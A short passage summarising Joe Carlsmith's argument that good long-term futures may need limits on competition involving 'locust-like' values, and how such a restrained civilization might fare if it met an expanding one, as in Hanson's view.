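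Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures probably require substantial limits on competition, at least when it involves locust-like values. He thinks unchecked competition could turn out badly enough to justify looking for limits despite the risks, and he accepts that his position isn't far from what liberal democracies already do when they regulate markets.

A civilization that restrained itself could also meet one that hadn't. Carlsmith guesses that life is too rare for anyone else to be within reach. If Hanson and colleagues are right instead, our descendants may eventually meet another expanding civilization and would need to be able to defend themselves by then.
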